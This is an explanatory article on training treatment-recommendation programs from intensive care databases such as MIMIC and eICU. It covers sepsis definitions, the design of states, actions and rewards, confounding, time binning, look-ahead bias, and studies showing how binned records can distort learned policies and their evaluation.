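# Learning treatment policies from intensive care records: data, choice of actions, and the risk of copying clinicians' errors

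## What is in an intensive care database, and what does it mean to learn a treatment policy from it?

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital ward for patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Staff there measure blood pressure, breathing and blood chemistry many times a day and adjust treatment as the measurements change. The hospital's computers store much of this information, and a few hospitals and companies have released such records for research with identifying details removed. Researchers use them, among other things, to train programs that recommend treatments. These programs learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing a treatment, or the probability of giving it, based on the patient's condition. A program can learn a policy by copying what the recorded clinicians did or by searching the same records for choices that led to better outcomes.

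### The clinical problem

Intensive care began as a specialty during a polio epidemic, when many patients needed mechanical ventilation for weeks (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*). A ventilator moves air in and out of the lungs, usually through a tube in the windpipe. Ventilation is still one of the main treatments in intensive care, but much of the research on learned policies concerns sepsis.

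Sepsis is "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection", in the definition that *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis* quotes. Blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and the organs receive too little blood. In septic shock, the severe form, the pressure stays so low that the patient needs vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the vessels. Antibiotics treat the infection. Intravenous fluids, mostly salt solutions called crystalloids, restore blood volume, and a ventilator takes over breathing if the lungs fail.

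*Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice* (Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond, 2026) summarises the Campaign's latest international guidelines. They recommend first giving a patient with low blood pressure a rapid dose of fluid, then starting a vasopressor early if the pressure does not recover. The initial target is a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg, or 60 to 65 in patients with septic shock aged 65 or over. According to the review *Sepsis*, patients should receive antibiotics within an hour of septic shock being recognised, or within three hours if sepsis is only possible, shock is absent and the suspicion persists. After the first 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, the guidelines allow either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid. Azevedo and colleagues note that randomised trials support only a minority of all the recommendations.

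In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) use sepsis as their running example and point out that clinicians vary widely in how they manage it. This variation is the reason to want a better policy. It also makes learning one from records conceivable, because if every doctor treated the same condition in the same way, the records would contain nothing to compare.

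Researchers mostly measure how ill a patient is with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, score. European intensive care specialists drew it up in 1994, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. It gives each of six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, heart and circulation, brain, kidneys) between 0 and 4 points, so the total runs from 0 to 24. In a patient with an infection, a rise of two points or more is the working criterion for sepsis. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) revised the thresholds using 3.34 million patient encounters, but policies published before then use the original version. The score reflects treatment as well as the state of the patient's body. Its circulation part depends on whether the patient is receiving a vasopressor, so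 a doctor's decision to start the drug can raise the score by itself.

### MIMIC-III and its relatives

The most used database in this field is MIMIC-III, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes its contents. The data come from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and cover 38,597 adults treated in its ICUs between 2001 and 2012. Some were treated more than once, so the database records 49,785 hospital admissions and 53,423 ICU stays for these adults. (One sentence in the paper gives 53,423 as the number of admissions, but its table of patients has the correct counts.) The database also includes 7,870 newborns.

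Half of the adult ICU stays lasted 2.1 days or less, which allows at most about a dozen decisions if each stay is divided into the four-hour bins common in sepsis research. The average admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements, but only one outcome for whether the patient survived. Patients died in hospital in 5,748 admissions, or 11.5%. The database therefore has far fewer outcomes than measurements, and most policies have to learn from the outcomes.

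The records sit in 26 linked tables. CHARTEVENTS holds what staff charted at the bedside, including heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate, which nurses verified about once an hour. LABEVENTS holds laboratory results. Fluids and infused drugs are split between INPUTEVENTS_CV and INPUTEVENTS_MV because the hospital used two bedside software systems over the period, Philips CareVue and iMDsoft MetaVision, and their infusion records differed too much to merge. OUTPUTEVENTS covers urine and drained fluid, PRESCRIPTIONS covers drug orders, and NOTEEVENTS contains free text, including nursing and physician notes, imaging reports and discharge summaries. Other tables hold diagnosis and procedure codes, many of which the hospital assigned for billing. Deaths in hospital come from the hospital's own records, and later deaths come from the Social Security Administration's Death Master File.

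Severity scores are missing from this list because the developers chose to release raw data and let researchers share scripts for calculated quantities, according to MIMIC's documentation. Two teams that both use MIMIC-III may therefore train on rather different numbers.

To comply with privacy rules, the developers shifted all of a patient's dates by one random offset, into the years 2100 to 2200. The shift preserves intervals, time of day and day of the week but hides the calendar year. A researcher can therefore tell only roughly whether a patient came before or after a change in medical practice, based on which of the two software systems recorded the stay. Patients over 89 appear with ages above 300, which a program would treat as real ages unless they were corrected first.

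MIMIC-III has not changed since version 1.4 came out in September 2016 (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*). *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) documents version 3.1 of its successor, MIMIC-IV. The main alternative from outside Boston is the eICU database, which draws on a remote monitoring service that Philips sells to hospitals.

| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV, version 3.1 | eICU |
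|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | one, in Boston | the same one | 208 across the United States |
| Years | 2001–2012 | 2008–2022 | 2014–2015 |
| ICU patients | 38,597 adults | 65,366 | 139,367 |
| ICU stays | 53,423 (adults) | 94,458 | 200,859 |
| Free-text notes | included | in a separate release | removed |
| Deaths | in hospital and afterwards | up to one year after discharge | status at discharge |

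The patient count usually given for MIMIC-IV, 364,627, includes many people who only visited the emergency department. Unlike MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV excludes newborns and takes all its ICU data from MetaVision. It also places each patient in a three-year period, which recovers some of the information lost when the real dates were removed. The two databases overlap from 2008 to 2012, so someone who trains a policy on MIMIC-III and tests it on all of MIMIC-IV may be testing it partly on the same patients, and is in any case testing it on the same hospital's practices.

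eICU avoids this problem, since the Boston hospital does not take part in the Philips service. It has weaknesses of its own. Only 152 of the 208 hospitals have any entries in the table of drug infusions, and in the others a patient on a high dose of norepinephrine can look exactly like a patient on none. An analyst who overlooks this will teach a program that many people recovered from shock untreated.

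Recent work tends to use MIMIC-IV. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) took their insulin records from it for *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, and *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* used version 3.1 of the database. eICU is also still used, for instance in *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score*. But many of the policies that people still discuss were learned from MIMIC-III and reflect its peculiarities.

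### Drugs ordered and drugs given

A treatment policy concerns what patients receive, but some hospital records show only what clinicians ordered. The PRESCRIPTIONS table in MIMIC-III, which has 4,156,450 entries, is a record of orders. According to MIMIC's page on the table, it does not show whether anyone later cancelled an order. It also lacks the time of day, so Johnson and colleagues renamed its start and end times as start and end dates. If an antibiotic appears only in this table, the table cannot show whether the patient received it within the hour that guidelines recommend, the next morning, or at all.

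Infusions are much better documented, because staff chart them as they run. MIMIC's guide to fluid inputs and outputs gives the example of a nurse who starts norepinephrine at 18:20 at 1 microgram per kilogram per minute, finds the blood pressure still too low, and doubles the rate at 18:25. MetaVision stores this as two rows, one from 18:20 to 18:25 and one from 18:25 onwards, each with its rate. CareVue stores the new rate at the minute of each change and, separately, the volume infused, usually once an hour, so the analyst has to combine the two. Better documentation is one practical reason why learned policies have mostly dealt with fluids and vasopressors rather than antibiotics. The importance of fluids and vasopressors in septic shock is surely another.

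For other drugs, MIMIC-IV has some record of what was given. According to MIMIC's *emar* page, nurses scan barcodes for the medicine and the patient, and the system stores the time with a label such as "Administered", "Delayed" or "Not Given". The *emar_detail* page describes a companion table that records the dose due and the dose given separately. But the hospital introduced the scanners between 2011 and 2013, so patients from earlier years have no such record. In eICU, the medication table again holds orders. Pollard and colleagues write that staff usually carried these out, but that this cannot be guaranteed.

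### Why the records are not an experiment

A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so that on average the groups differ in nothing else, whereas clinicians in a hospital choose treatments for reasons that usually relate to how the patient is likely to fare. Gottesman and colleagues give the standard example of severely ill septic patients, who may receive fluids earlier than healthier patients and still die more often because they were sicker to begin with. Someone analysing the data naively would conclude that early fluids kill. This error comes from confounding, in which a third factor, here severity, influences both the treatment and the outcome and creates a false link between them.

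Researchers can correct for severity only as far as the database records it. Clinicians also act on things that are recorded only in free text or not at all, such as the colour of the skin, a relative's account of the past week, or a patient's wish not to go on a ventilator. Clinical judgement also affects what gets measured. A worried doctor orders another blood test, so the fact that a measurement exists carries information about the patient, and a missing value is not necessarily normal.

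Billing codes need particular care because the hospital assigns diagnosis codes for the whole admission, and the primary ones in MIMIC-III come from the patient's discharge. A program that receives such a code as part of the patient's condition on the first day learns from information that doctors did not have at the time. The codes also serve administrative needs. Unspecified septicaemia is the primary code in 4.2% of adult admissions, but this figure is a poor guide to how many patients had sepsis alongside another condition.

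### One patient in three steps

Researchers describe each stay in a fixed set of terms so that a program can learn from it. The example here is an invented patient, a 70-year-old woman with pneumonia and falling blood pressure, at three successive time steps. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, though it can also rise for other reasons.

| Time step | State | Action | Reward that follows |
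|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pressure 54 mmHg, lactate 4.1 mmol/L, urine 15 mL/h | 1,000 mL of fluid, no vasopressor | 0 |
| 1 | pressure 58 mmHg, lactate 3.6 mmol/L, urine 20 mL/h | 500 mL of fluid, norepinephrine started | 0 |
| 2 | pressure 68 mmHg, lactate 2.2 mmol/L, urine 45 mL/h | no extra fluid, norepinephrine continued | +100 |

The state is the summary of the patient that the program is given at one time step. The action is the treatment chosen at that step from a list the researchers drew up beforehand. The reward is the number that the program may be trained to maximise; here it is +100 because she leaves hospital alive, and it would have been −100 had she died. Her trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards.

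A policy, usually written *π*, assigns a probability to each action in each state. The clinicians in the database have a policy in this sense, although none of them wrote it down. If the records contain 200 time steps similar to this patient's step 1, and clinicians started norepinephrine in 120 of them and gave fluid alone in 80, their policy in that state is 0.6 for starting norepinephrine and 0.4 for fluid alone. These probabilities may combine the choices of some doctors who always start the drug in that state and others who never do.

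### The Markov decision process

The mathematical frame around this vocabulary is the Markov decision process. Frost and colleagues define it as a tuple, that is, an ordered list of ingredients:

*M* = (*S*, *A*, *T*, *μ*₀, *R*, *γ*)

- *S* is the set of all possible states. The patient's state at time *t* is *s*ₜ.
- *A* is the set of available actions, and *a*ₜ is the action at time *t*.
- *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is the probability that the patient moves to state *s*ₜ₊₁ after action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ. For the patient above it would include the chance that her pressure reaches 68 after norepinephrine, and the chance that it does not.
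- *μ*₀ gives the probability of each starting state, so it describes what kind of patients arrive.
- *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) is the reward for that step.
- *γ* (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The aim is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory:

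*J*(*π*) = E[ Σₜ *γ*ᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) ]

E stands for the average over all the trajectories that could arise when patients start according to *μ*₀, respond according to *T*, and receive treatment according to *π*. With *γ* = 0.99, the invented patient's return is 0 + 0 + 0.99² × 100, or about 98. If she had survived after thirty steps instead of three, it would be about 75. Deaths are discounted in the same way, so a death at the third step counts as about −98 and one at the thirtieth as about −75. Choosing *γ* therefore involves a value judgment about whether a later death should count as less bad, even if nobody has considered the question.

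Researchers choose *S*, *A*, *R* and *γ*, but *T* and *μ*₀ depend on the patients and are unknown. The database contains only a sample of what happened under the treatments clinicians chose.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so earlier history adds no information. This is plainly false for a patient described by three numbers, because it also matters whether she has already had one litre of fluid or six, and whether her heart was weak before she fell ill. One remedy is to put more of the history into the state. Another is to treat her true condition as hidden, as in the partially observable Markov decision process described by Frost and colleagues. This model adds a set of observations *o*ₜ, such as blood pressure and heart rate, and a probability *Z*(*o*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋₁) of seeing each observation given the true state and the previous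 action. It fits medicine better, but researchers often treat the recorded summary as if it were the state. Anything the doctor saw that the summary lacks then becomes a source of confounding.

### Copying the choices or improving on them

Imitation learning trains a program to choose what the recorded clinicians chose. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the program predicts the recorded action from the state. It needs no reward and ignores outcomes, so the choices made for a patient who died count as much as those made for one who recovered. For the 200 similar time steps above, a perfect copy would give norepinephrine a probability of 0.6, or would always recommend it if the program has to name the single most likely action. Such a program can be useful as a description of ordinary practice or as a standard of comparison, and it usually stays close to what doctors do. But training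 treats every recorded action as correct, so if clinicians regularly start a drug too late, the program learns to start it late too.

Offline reinforcement learning uses the same records, but to find the policy with the highest expected return. "Offline" means that the program learns from a fixed set of records without trying out any treatments. Suppose that 78 of the 120 patients who received norepinephrine survived (65%), as did 60 of the 80 who received fluid alone (75%). Ignoring the discount, the average reward is +30 for the first group and +50 for the second, so the program would learn to choose fluid alone, even though the clinicians gave norepinephrine more often. In this way it can improve on the clinicians' decisions. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, the sepsis program described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*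 (2018). But if the clinicians kept norepinephrine for patients who looked worse in some way that the state does not capture, then the ten-point difference in survival comes from who received the drug, and the program has learned to withhold it from people who need it. The copying program avoids this particular mistake because it does not compare the two groups' outcomes.

In games and robotics, reinforcement learning programs usually learn by trial and error. They try an action, observe the result and adjust. Some imitation methods work in a similar way, letting a half-trained program act while an expert corrects it. Neither approach is acceptable with intensive care patients. To find out that a dose is harmful, the program would have to give it, and Frost and colleagues regard such a risk as unjustifiable outside a formal trial. Johnson and colleagues also report that the review boards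 that approved MIMIC-III waived individual consent partly because the project had no effect on clinical care. So the program has to learn from the treatments that clinicians gave. If few patients in a given state received a certain treatment, the program has little data on it and no way to collect more.

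## How does a patient's stay become a sequence of states and decisions?

The record of an intensive care stay is a long list of entries made at irregular times, such as a blood pressure at 10:03, a lactate result at 10:47 and a new norepinephrine rate at 11:12. Before a program can learn from these entries, researchers have to select the patients, choose the variables, fill in missing values, divide each stay into equal intervals and decide where it ends, and each of these steps discards some information.

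Most sepsis studies divide a patient's stay into steps in much the same way, partly because they share code. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a trajectory runs from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, in four-hour bins, giving at most 18 steps. Its preprocessing code comes from Subramanian and Killian. Sun and Tang (2025) started from the same code in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, and they trace the four-hour bin back to the AI Clinician. Of the 13 earlier sepsis studies they list, ten used four-hour steps, two used one-hour steps and one tried both.

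### Who counts as septic, and from when

MIMIC does not record when sepsis began, so researchers infer it from the current definition, Sepsis-3, which combines an infection with a two-point rise in the SOFA score. MIMIC also does not record when a doctor first suspected an infection, so researchers must estimate that time from other events. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) describe a common method in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*. Researchers look for a blood culture and a course of antibiotics close together. If the antibiotic came first, the culture must follow within 24 hours; if the culture came first, the antibiotic must follow within 72 hours. The earlier of the two is the time of suspected infection. Researchers then search a window around that time, for instance from 24 hours before it to 12 hours after, for the first moment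 when the SOFA score is two points above its initial value.

The definition gives one time for suspected infection and another for organ failure, but does not specify which is the onset. Suppose a doctor takes a culture at 14:00 on Monday, a nurse gives the first antibiotic at 16:00, and the SOFA score has risen by two points at midnight. Onset is midnight if researchers date it by organ failure and 14:00 if they date it by suspicion of infection. Some researchers use whichever comes first, which here is 14:00. Cohen and colleagues found all three conventions in the literature and applied each to MIMIC-III, counting between 867 and 2,178 ICU admissions with sepsis depending on the convention.

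Cohen and colleagues were building early-warning models, not treatment policies, but their results show how much the choice of sepsis onset time matters. Their weakest model under the suspicion convention scored 0.844 and their best under the earliest-event convention scored 0.829, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Much of the difference arose because the team excluded patients who became septic within four hours of arrival, and the earliest-event convention puts more patients in that group. For a treatment policy, the ten hours between 14:00 and midnight would shift the whole trajectory by two and a half bins, so it would contain different decisions.

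Clinicians would often treat before the official onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres case histories drawn from eight real sepsis patients and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). A system that prompts treatment at the Sepsis-3 onset would therefore prompt it late. However, all eight patients had sepsis, so the survey does not measure how many other patients the same clinicians would have treated needlessly.

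A window that opens 24 hours before onset includes the time at which these clinicians would have acted, but also hours in which nobody knew that the patient would become septic. The program trains on those early hours only for patients who later met the criteria for sepsis, but a doctor using it that early would not know whether the patient would later meet them.

The criteria also miss patients who have sepsis. *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* compared the criteria with reference labels and found a sensitivity of around 55% for sepsis onset, mainly because the criteria dated the onset late or did not detect it at all. Their specificity was around 92%, so they rarely labelled a patient without sepsis as septic.

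### Which stays researchers remove

The usual set-up leaves out patients in palliative care. If a family and the doctors have agreed to stop treatment, the patient receives little and dies, and a program could wrongly attribute the death to the low doses. Records do not always mark such decisions, so some researchers guess at them. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025), a public set of sepsis trajectories drawn from MIMIC-IV, excludes everyone who died shortly after admission to the ICU, because an early death may mean that care was withdrawn. Some of those patients must have died despite full treatment, so this rule also removes the patients for whom the first few hours mattered most.

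Other exclusions depend on the data rather than the clinical question. *medR* (2026), which trains policies on MIMIC-IV, excludes patients who stayed less than 24 hours or are missing more than 60% of their data. *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) excludes stays with severe gaps or invalid treatment records. Sun and Tang kept only stays of at least eight hours so they could compare time steps of up to that length on the same patients. The resulting cohorts differ greatly in size.

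| Study | Database | Cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | MIMIC-III | 867 to 2,178 admissions |
| *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* | MIMIC-III | about 12,600 patients |
| Sun and Tang | MIMIC-III | 18,377 ICU stays |
| *medR* | MIMIC-IV | 7,501 patients |
| Huang and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | 35,239 patients |

The numbers at the top are small because an early-warning model needs patients who were not yet septic on arrival. Cohen and colleagues therefore also removed patients who had antibiotics before the ICU, most surgical patients with planned operations, and everyone in the older CareVue system, where antibiotic records are patchy. But both MIMIC-IV cohorts are used for research on sepsis care, and one is nearly five times the size of the other.

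Minimum-stay rules also depend on information that is unavailable when a patient arrives, namely whether she will still be in the unit 24 hours later. They leave patients who died or recovered quickly out of the training data, yet a doctor would have to consult the policy for them too.

Not all of the remaining patients fit the usual picture of sepsis. In the cohort of Huang and colleagues, 66.3% have a record of antibiotics and 16.9% of a vasopressor. The antibiotic figure is oddly low, since antibiotics are the basic treatment for sepsis. This is probably because a positive culture alone counts as evidence of infection and the medication records have gaps. A program can learn about giving vasopressors from only about 6,000 of the 35,239 patients.

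### Variables and missing values

Sun and Tang describe a patient at each step with 38 numbers. Thirty-three of them change over time, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and five are fixed. *medR* uses 46 numbers. These descriptions leave out everything else in the record, including the free-text notes.

Some of the numbers are estimates. When preparing MIMIC-Sepsis, Huang and colleagues used the flow rate and type of device to estimate the fraction of oxygen a patient was breathing, and used a scale that nurses use for sedation to infer scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale. They also tested the effect of leaving a patient's current treatments off the list. One of their neural networks predicted whether a patient would need a vasopressor within the next 24 hours. It scored 0.911 with treatments among its inputs and 0.779 without them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.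 Part of the gain surely comes from patients who are already on the drug and stay on it.

Doctors may order a lactate test only two or three times a day, so many four-hour bins contain no result, but most learning methods need a number in every cell. Researchers usually fill the gaps by carrying the last value forward. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) does this and, where there is no earlier value, enters the median for that variable. If a patient's lactate was 4.1 at 06:00 and nobody repeated the test until 18:00, the state shows 4.1 until then, and the program cannot distinguish an old result from a new one. The median has a different problem, because it comes only from patients whose doctors thought the test was worth ordering.

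Huang and colleagues carry a value forward only for a limited time, which depends on the variable and is longer for weight than for heart rate. They fill the remaining gaps by drawing a straight line between neighbouring values if the variable is rarely missing (under 5%), or by using values from similar patients if it has moderate gaps. They drop variables that are more than 80% missing.

Filling the gaps between measurements with straight lines introduces a subtle error, because each estimate depends partly on a later measurement. Suppose a patient's lactate is 4.0 at 08:00 and 2.0 at 16:00, and she receives a litre of fluid at 13:00. The line gives a value of 3.0 at noon, so she seems to have been improving before she received the fluid, even though the lower noon value is partly due to the fluid's effect.

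A stricter approach is to discard incomplete intervals. *TECM* (2025), a study of the blood thinner heparin in patients with sepsis after surgery, drops any four-hour window that lacks a heparin dose or one of the main measurements behind the SOFA score. This avoids using estimates for missing values, but it keeps the windows in which staff measured and recorded the most, and it may leave time gaps between a patient's remaining steps.

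### Cutting time into bins

With the variables in place, the researcher chooses a starting time *t*₀ and a bin width Δ*t*. Step *k* covers the interval from

*t*ₖ = *t*₀ + *k*Δ*t*

up to, but not including, *t*ₖ₊₁. All the rows in that interval then collapse into one state and one action. For vital signs and laboratory results the usual summary is the mean. For fluids it is the total volume, and for vasopressors Sun and Tang take the highest dose in the interval. (They then sort both doses into levels, which is a matter for the next section.)

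Summarizing each time bin with a single value discards the order of events within it, the extremes, and the number of separate decisions. A patient whose mean arterial pressure is 45 mmHg for two hours and 85 for the next two has an average of 65, the target that guidelines recommend. If a nurse raises norepinephrine three times within one bin, the record shows a single decision.

### Where the trajectory ends

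A trajectory ends when the patient dies, leaves, or reaches the end of the window, which is usually 48 hours after onset. Many patients are still in hospital then. The data exclude their later treatment, but that treatment can still affect the reward, which usually depends on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. If a patient dies on day 30 from an infection she caught on day 20, the last recorded step is given a reward of −100, and the learning algorithm attributes this penalty to the fluids and vasopressors given in the first three days.

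Sun and Tang use an earlier outcome. They assign a reward of +100 if the patient is alive at discharge or at the end of the trajectory, which lasts at most 80 hours, and 0 otherwise. This links the reward more closely to treatment, but a patient who survives that period and dies a week later would seem to count as a success. In MIMIC-Sepsis, 14.5% of patients died in hospital and 25.1% died within 90 days, so about one patient in ten changes from a good outcome to a bad one when the researcher measures 90-day mortality instead of in-hospital mortality.

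### A glucose reading at 10:20

Binning distorts the record most when a measurement and the response to it fall in the same interval. Insulin illustrates this well because nurses adjust it in direct response to blood glucose. Suppose an ICU patient, invented for this example, is on an insulin infusion of 2 units per hour. Her glucose averages 7.1 mmol/L between 04:00 and 08:00, then measures 7.2 at 08:20, 7.6 at 09:20 and 13.0 at 10:20. At 10:40 the nurse doubles the infusion to 4 units per hour. Her glucose falls to 11.0 by 11:40 and averages 8.0 over the next four hours.

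With four-hour bins, everything from 08:20 to 11:40 goes into the interval from 08:00 to 12:00. The four readings average 9.7, just under the 10.0 at which doctors would call blood sugar high here, so the spike no longer shows. The insulin rate was 2 for 160 minutes and 4 for 80, which averages to 2.7, a rate that nobody set. The researcher now has to pair a state with an action, and there are two ways to do it.

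| | State: glucose (mmol/L) | Action: insulin (units/h) | Next state: glucose (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 13.0 at 10:20 | 2 raised to 4 at 10:40 | 11.0 at 11:40 |
| State from the same bin | 9.7 (08:00–12:00) | 2.7 (08:00–12:00) | 8.0 (12:00–16:00) |
| State from the bin before | 7.1 (04:00–08:00) | 2.7 (08:00–12:00) | 9.7 (08:00–12:00) |

If the state comes from the same bin as the decision, it includes the 11:40 reading, which the nurse could not have known at 10:40 and which her decision had lowered. If the state comes from the bin before, the record reverses cause and effect, showing a patient with normal glucose whose glucose rose after the patient received more insulin. A program that copies clinicians would learn to raise insulin at a glucose of 7.1, which could push glucose dangerously low, and one that compares outcomes would learn that insulin raises glucose.

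One-hour bins would not separate this patient's spike at 10:20 from the change at 10:40, because both fall in the same hour. Half-hour bins would put the spike in the interval before the change. Whether the two events are separated depends on where the bin edges fall.

### Off by a beat

Sepsis studies have commonly paired a patient's state with treatment from the same time bin. In this design, which Sun and Tang trace to the AI Clinician, each four-hour interval is one step and supplies both the measurements and the treatments. A treatment is therefore indexed with measurements that partly come after it, although it belongs with the measurements before it. *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, May 2026) examined how this indexing error affects sepsis policies. Frost and colleagues summarise the finding as a significant risk of look-ahead bias, because anything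 measured after a treatment starts also reflects the treatment.

Averaging measurements over a time bin can obscure both why clinicians started a vasopressor and what it did. Suppose that a patient with sepsis has a mean arterial pressure of 52 mmHg at 08:00, a nurse starts norepinephrine at 08:10, and the pressure is about 68 for the rest of the morning. The average for the bin covering that morning is in the mid-sixties. A program trained to copy clinicians from such bins learns that they start norepinephrine at a pressure in the mid-sixties. To a program trained to improve outcomes, the drug seems to have done almost nothing, even though it restored the pressure within minutes, because the state already includes most of the benefit and the next state is hardly better.

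The error is simple to correct in code. The recommended correction is to take the state from the window immediately before the action. Sun and Tang do this by summarising the patient's history up to the end of one window and pairing it with the treatment in the next. However, *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models*, from August 2026, still uses the older approach, taking measurements and treatments from the same four-hour window.

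The correction prevents the program from using information from after the decision, but it also excludes whatever prompted the decision if that happened in the same window, as the third row of the glucose table shows. With four-hour windows, a measurement from the start of one window can be paired with a treatment from the end of the next, almost eight hours later.

### How often the order reverses, and what it costs

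Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in real records. They studied 12,238 ICU patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV and looked for reactive pairs, in which clinicians increased insulin within four hours of a glucose reading above 10.0 mmol/L, or reduced or stopped it within four hours of a reading below 3.9 mmol/L. They found 39,342 pairs for high glucose and 2,049 for low glucose, with median delays of 14 and 8 minutes. They then grouped the data into windows of one, two, three and four hours, taking the state from the preceding window, as recommended.

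More than 70% of the pairs fell into a single bin and so came out in reverse order. The share was high even with one-hour bins and rose as the bins widened. This is unsurprising. If the bin edges fall at random, a rough calculation shows that two events 14 minutes apart share a one-hour bin about 77% of the time and a four-hour bin about 94% of the time. Staff respond to glucose within minutes, so a bin much longer than their response time will usually contain both events.

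A program trained on data with some reversed records might still learn a good policy from the rest. Frost and colleagues tested this on 30 virtual patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. They used the UVA/Padova simulator, a model of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. They assigned 18 patients to training, six to tuning and six to the final test. They also altered the simulator so that the time between insulin decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to two hours.

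Another program, trained by trial and error inside the simulator, acted as the clinician. The team chose a version that reached only 70 to 80% of its best performance, to leave room for improvement, and recorded 10 million ten-minute steps of its treatment. They prepared several training sets from this record. One kept the real decision times, another treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, and two more averaged the data into bins of two and four hours. On each set, they trained a behavioural cloning program and two offline reinforcement learning programs 50 times each, then used the resulting policies to treat the test patients.

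The reinforcement learning programs trained on the real decision times clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Results got worse as the intervals grew, and every program trained on four-hour bins did worse than the clinician whose records it had learned from, including the one that only copied the clinician. The largest loss, compared with training on the real times, was 60% on a glucose control score where random treatment counts as zero. This does not mean that deaths or dangerous episodes rose by 60%.

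To test whether a researcher with only the records would have noticed the problem, the team applied fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from old data, to each training set. The estimates were fairly accurate on the data with real times and on the ten-minute version. On the binned data, the estimated returns were 1.5 to 3 times better than those the programs achieved, and the programs at best matched the simulated clinician. Fitted Q-evaluation used the same distorted records as the training, so its estimates had the same errors.

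This is the most worrying result in the study, because 43 of the 50 healthcare studies the team reviewed had resampled their data. It is less certain how far the result applies to sepsis, because the simulated patients have diabetes and are not critically ill. Their state includes little more than glucose, insulin, food and the time of day. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple state may make binning look more harmful than it would be with dozens of variables. They also drew decision times at random, whereas real staff return sooner when a patient is doing badly.

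Another reason for caution about the 60% is that programs trained on four-hour bins were never tested on a four-hour schedule. They could decide either every ten minutes or at the random intervals, so some of their loss must come from the unfamiliar timing and not from distorted records. The design is defensible, though, because a program trained on binned data would meet the same problem in a hospital, where decisions aren't made exactly every four hours.

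### Are shorter steps the answer?

Researchers could use shorter time steps if long ones cause the trouble. Sun and Tang tested this on sepsis records from MIMIC-III. They prepared the same 18,377 stays with steps of one, two, four and eight hours, trained policies on each version by the same method, and used held-out records to estimate the survival rate under each policy. The clinicians' figure was 94.1%. The table gives results for their main set of policies, each tested on records with the same step length as its training data.

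| Step | Most steps in a trajectory | Estimated survival (95% interval) | Effective number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 95.8% (93.5–97.9) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 95.2% (92.6–97.1) | 81 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 94.9% (92.5–96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 94.1% (92.0–95.7) | 306 |

The estimates fall as the steps lengthen, but the intervals overlap almost entirely, and each contains the clinicians' 94.1%. The intervals are wide because the estimate gives most weight to patients whose recorded care resembled the policy's advice. Care has many more chances to differ from that advice over 80 decisions than over 10, so with one-hour steps, a test set of about 2,750 stays carried only as much information as 48 patients (last column).

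Policies with different time steps are tested differently, so Sun and Tang also converted each policy's advice to the other step lengths. On one-hour records, the one- and two-hour policies did better than the eight-hour policy. On four-hour records, the one-, two- and four-hour policies were practically equal, at 94.9%. When they trained a second set of policies with a different model of the clinicians' behaviour, the pattern changed and the results became less stable. They conclude that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall in the main set of policies. They are right that four hours deserves no special status, but the differences are too small to show that shorter steps would save lives.

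They are also estimates from binned records, and such estimates were unreliable in the simulator. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. Four-hour bins clearly did harm in the simulator, where the true result was known. The sepsis study had only a retrospective estimate, which showed little difference but might have missed a large one.

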